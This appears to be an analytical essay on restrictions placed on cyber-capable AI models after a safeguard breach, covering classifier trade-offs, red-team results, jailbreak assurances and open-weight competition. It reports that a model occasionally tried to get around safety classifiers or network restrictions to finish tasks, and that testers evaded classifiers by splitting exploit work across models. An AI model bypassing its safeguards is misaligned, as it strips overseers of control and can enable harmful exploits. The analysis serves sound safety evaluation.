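The government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said the preceding weeks had been spent working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". International partners in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5, so for a time defenders' access depended on their country as well as their credentials.

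Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On Anthropic's own account, this was a poor trade on security grounds alone, because weaker models could already do what the technique had unlocked. The classifier's main benefit was probably that it helped Anthropic bring the model back.

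By a rough count, 19 days without the model disrupted as many sessions as 380 days of safeguards that interrupt 5% of them (19 / 0.05 = 380). The real difference was larger, because users still got an answer from Opus 4.8 in most interrupted sessions. A developer deciding how strict to make a narrow restriction therefore has to consider how a government will react to a breach, even one the developer thinks is minor.

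### Whether the safeguards hold

The Amazon report showed that Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect, but it didn't show that attackers could freely use the model's hacking skill. Before launch, a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every such jailbreak, but it hopes to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

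Later tests of Fable 5.1 were also mostly reassuring. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it produced one by combining innocuous-looking material from Fable 5.1 with work by a less capable model. Another testing company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual use.

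Better classifiers may not prevent exploits like these four, because a classifier can check only what passes through its own model, and each piece of the work that does may be harmless by itself. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do comparable work unaided, which would make Fable 5.1's contribution unimportant. That is plausible for well-known flaws, but it would need testing for flaws that only the strongest models can exploit.

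Anthropic's public assurances have also become weaker. On 30 June it wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September it wrote that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Its severity scale also counts how easily an attacker can find a technique and turn it into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that takes months of specialist work might not be critical. The change in wording doesn't imply that anyone has found such a jailbreak.

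Restrictions have to hold against the model as well as its users. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Even at this low rate, an agent that produces a million completions could make dozens of attempts.

### When other models catch up

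Even a restriction that nobody can bypass prevents less harm once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in the Amazon report. But Anthropic considered these tasks routine defensive work, so the result doesn't show that an open-weight model can write exploits as reliably as Mythos 5.

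On Anthropic's Firefox test, its Mythos 5.1 model produced working exploits in 98% of trials, nearly ten percentage points more than Mythos 5 less than three months earlier. By November, the cheaper Opus 5.5 had passed Mythos 5.1 on simulated attacks. thezvi expects that keeping a model smaller and leaving out cyber training will gain developers only "some time".

Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI could not rule out that its own model, Astra, had Critical cyber capability. Less than two months later, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to defenders. The companies used different tests, so these dates don't show when the models reached the same level. OpenAI and Google also restricted access, so their progress didn't automatically give attackers these capabilities.

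The more important date for a developer deciding how long to keep a restriction is when someone releases an equally skilled model without comparable safeguards or with downloadable weights. Running the Firefox test on each new open-weight model would help identify that date. If one reached Mythos 5's score, blocking that level of exploit writing would prevent much less harm, though it might still deter people who can't run a large model themselves.

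Nobody has published a count of the attacks these restrictions have prevented, and the number of blocked requests is a poor substitute. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests for exploits, 950 from legitimate testers and 50 from criminals. If 40 of the criminals find another tool, the 1,000 blocks have stopped only ten criminals. Developers could improve the estimate by tracking what blocked accounts do next, and Anthropic already keeps this traffic for 30 days.

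The retention rule has made outside testing harder. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the test's secret questions. Independent testers also could not use Mythos 5 at launch, so they had no unrestricted version to compare with Fable 5 and could not measure what its users were missing.
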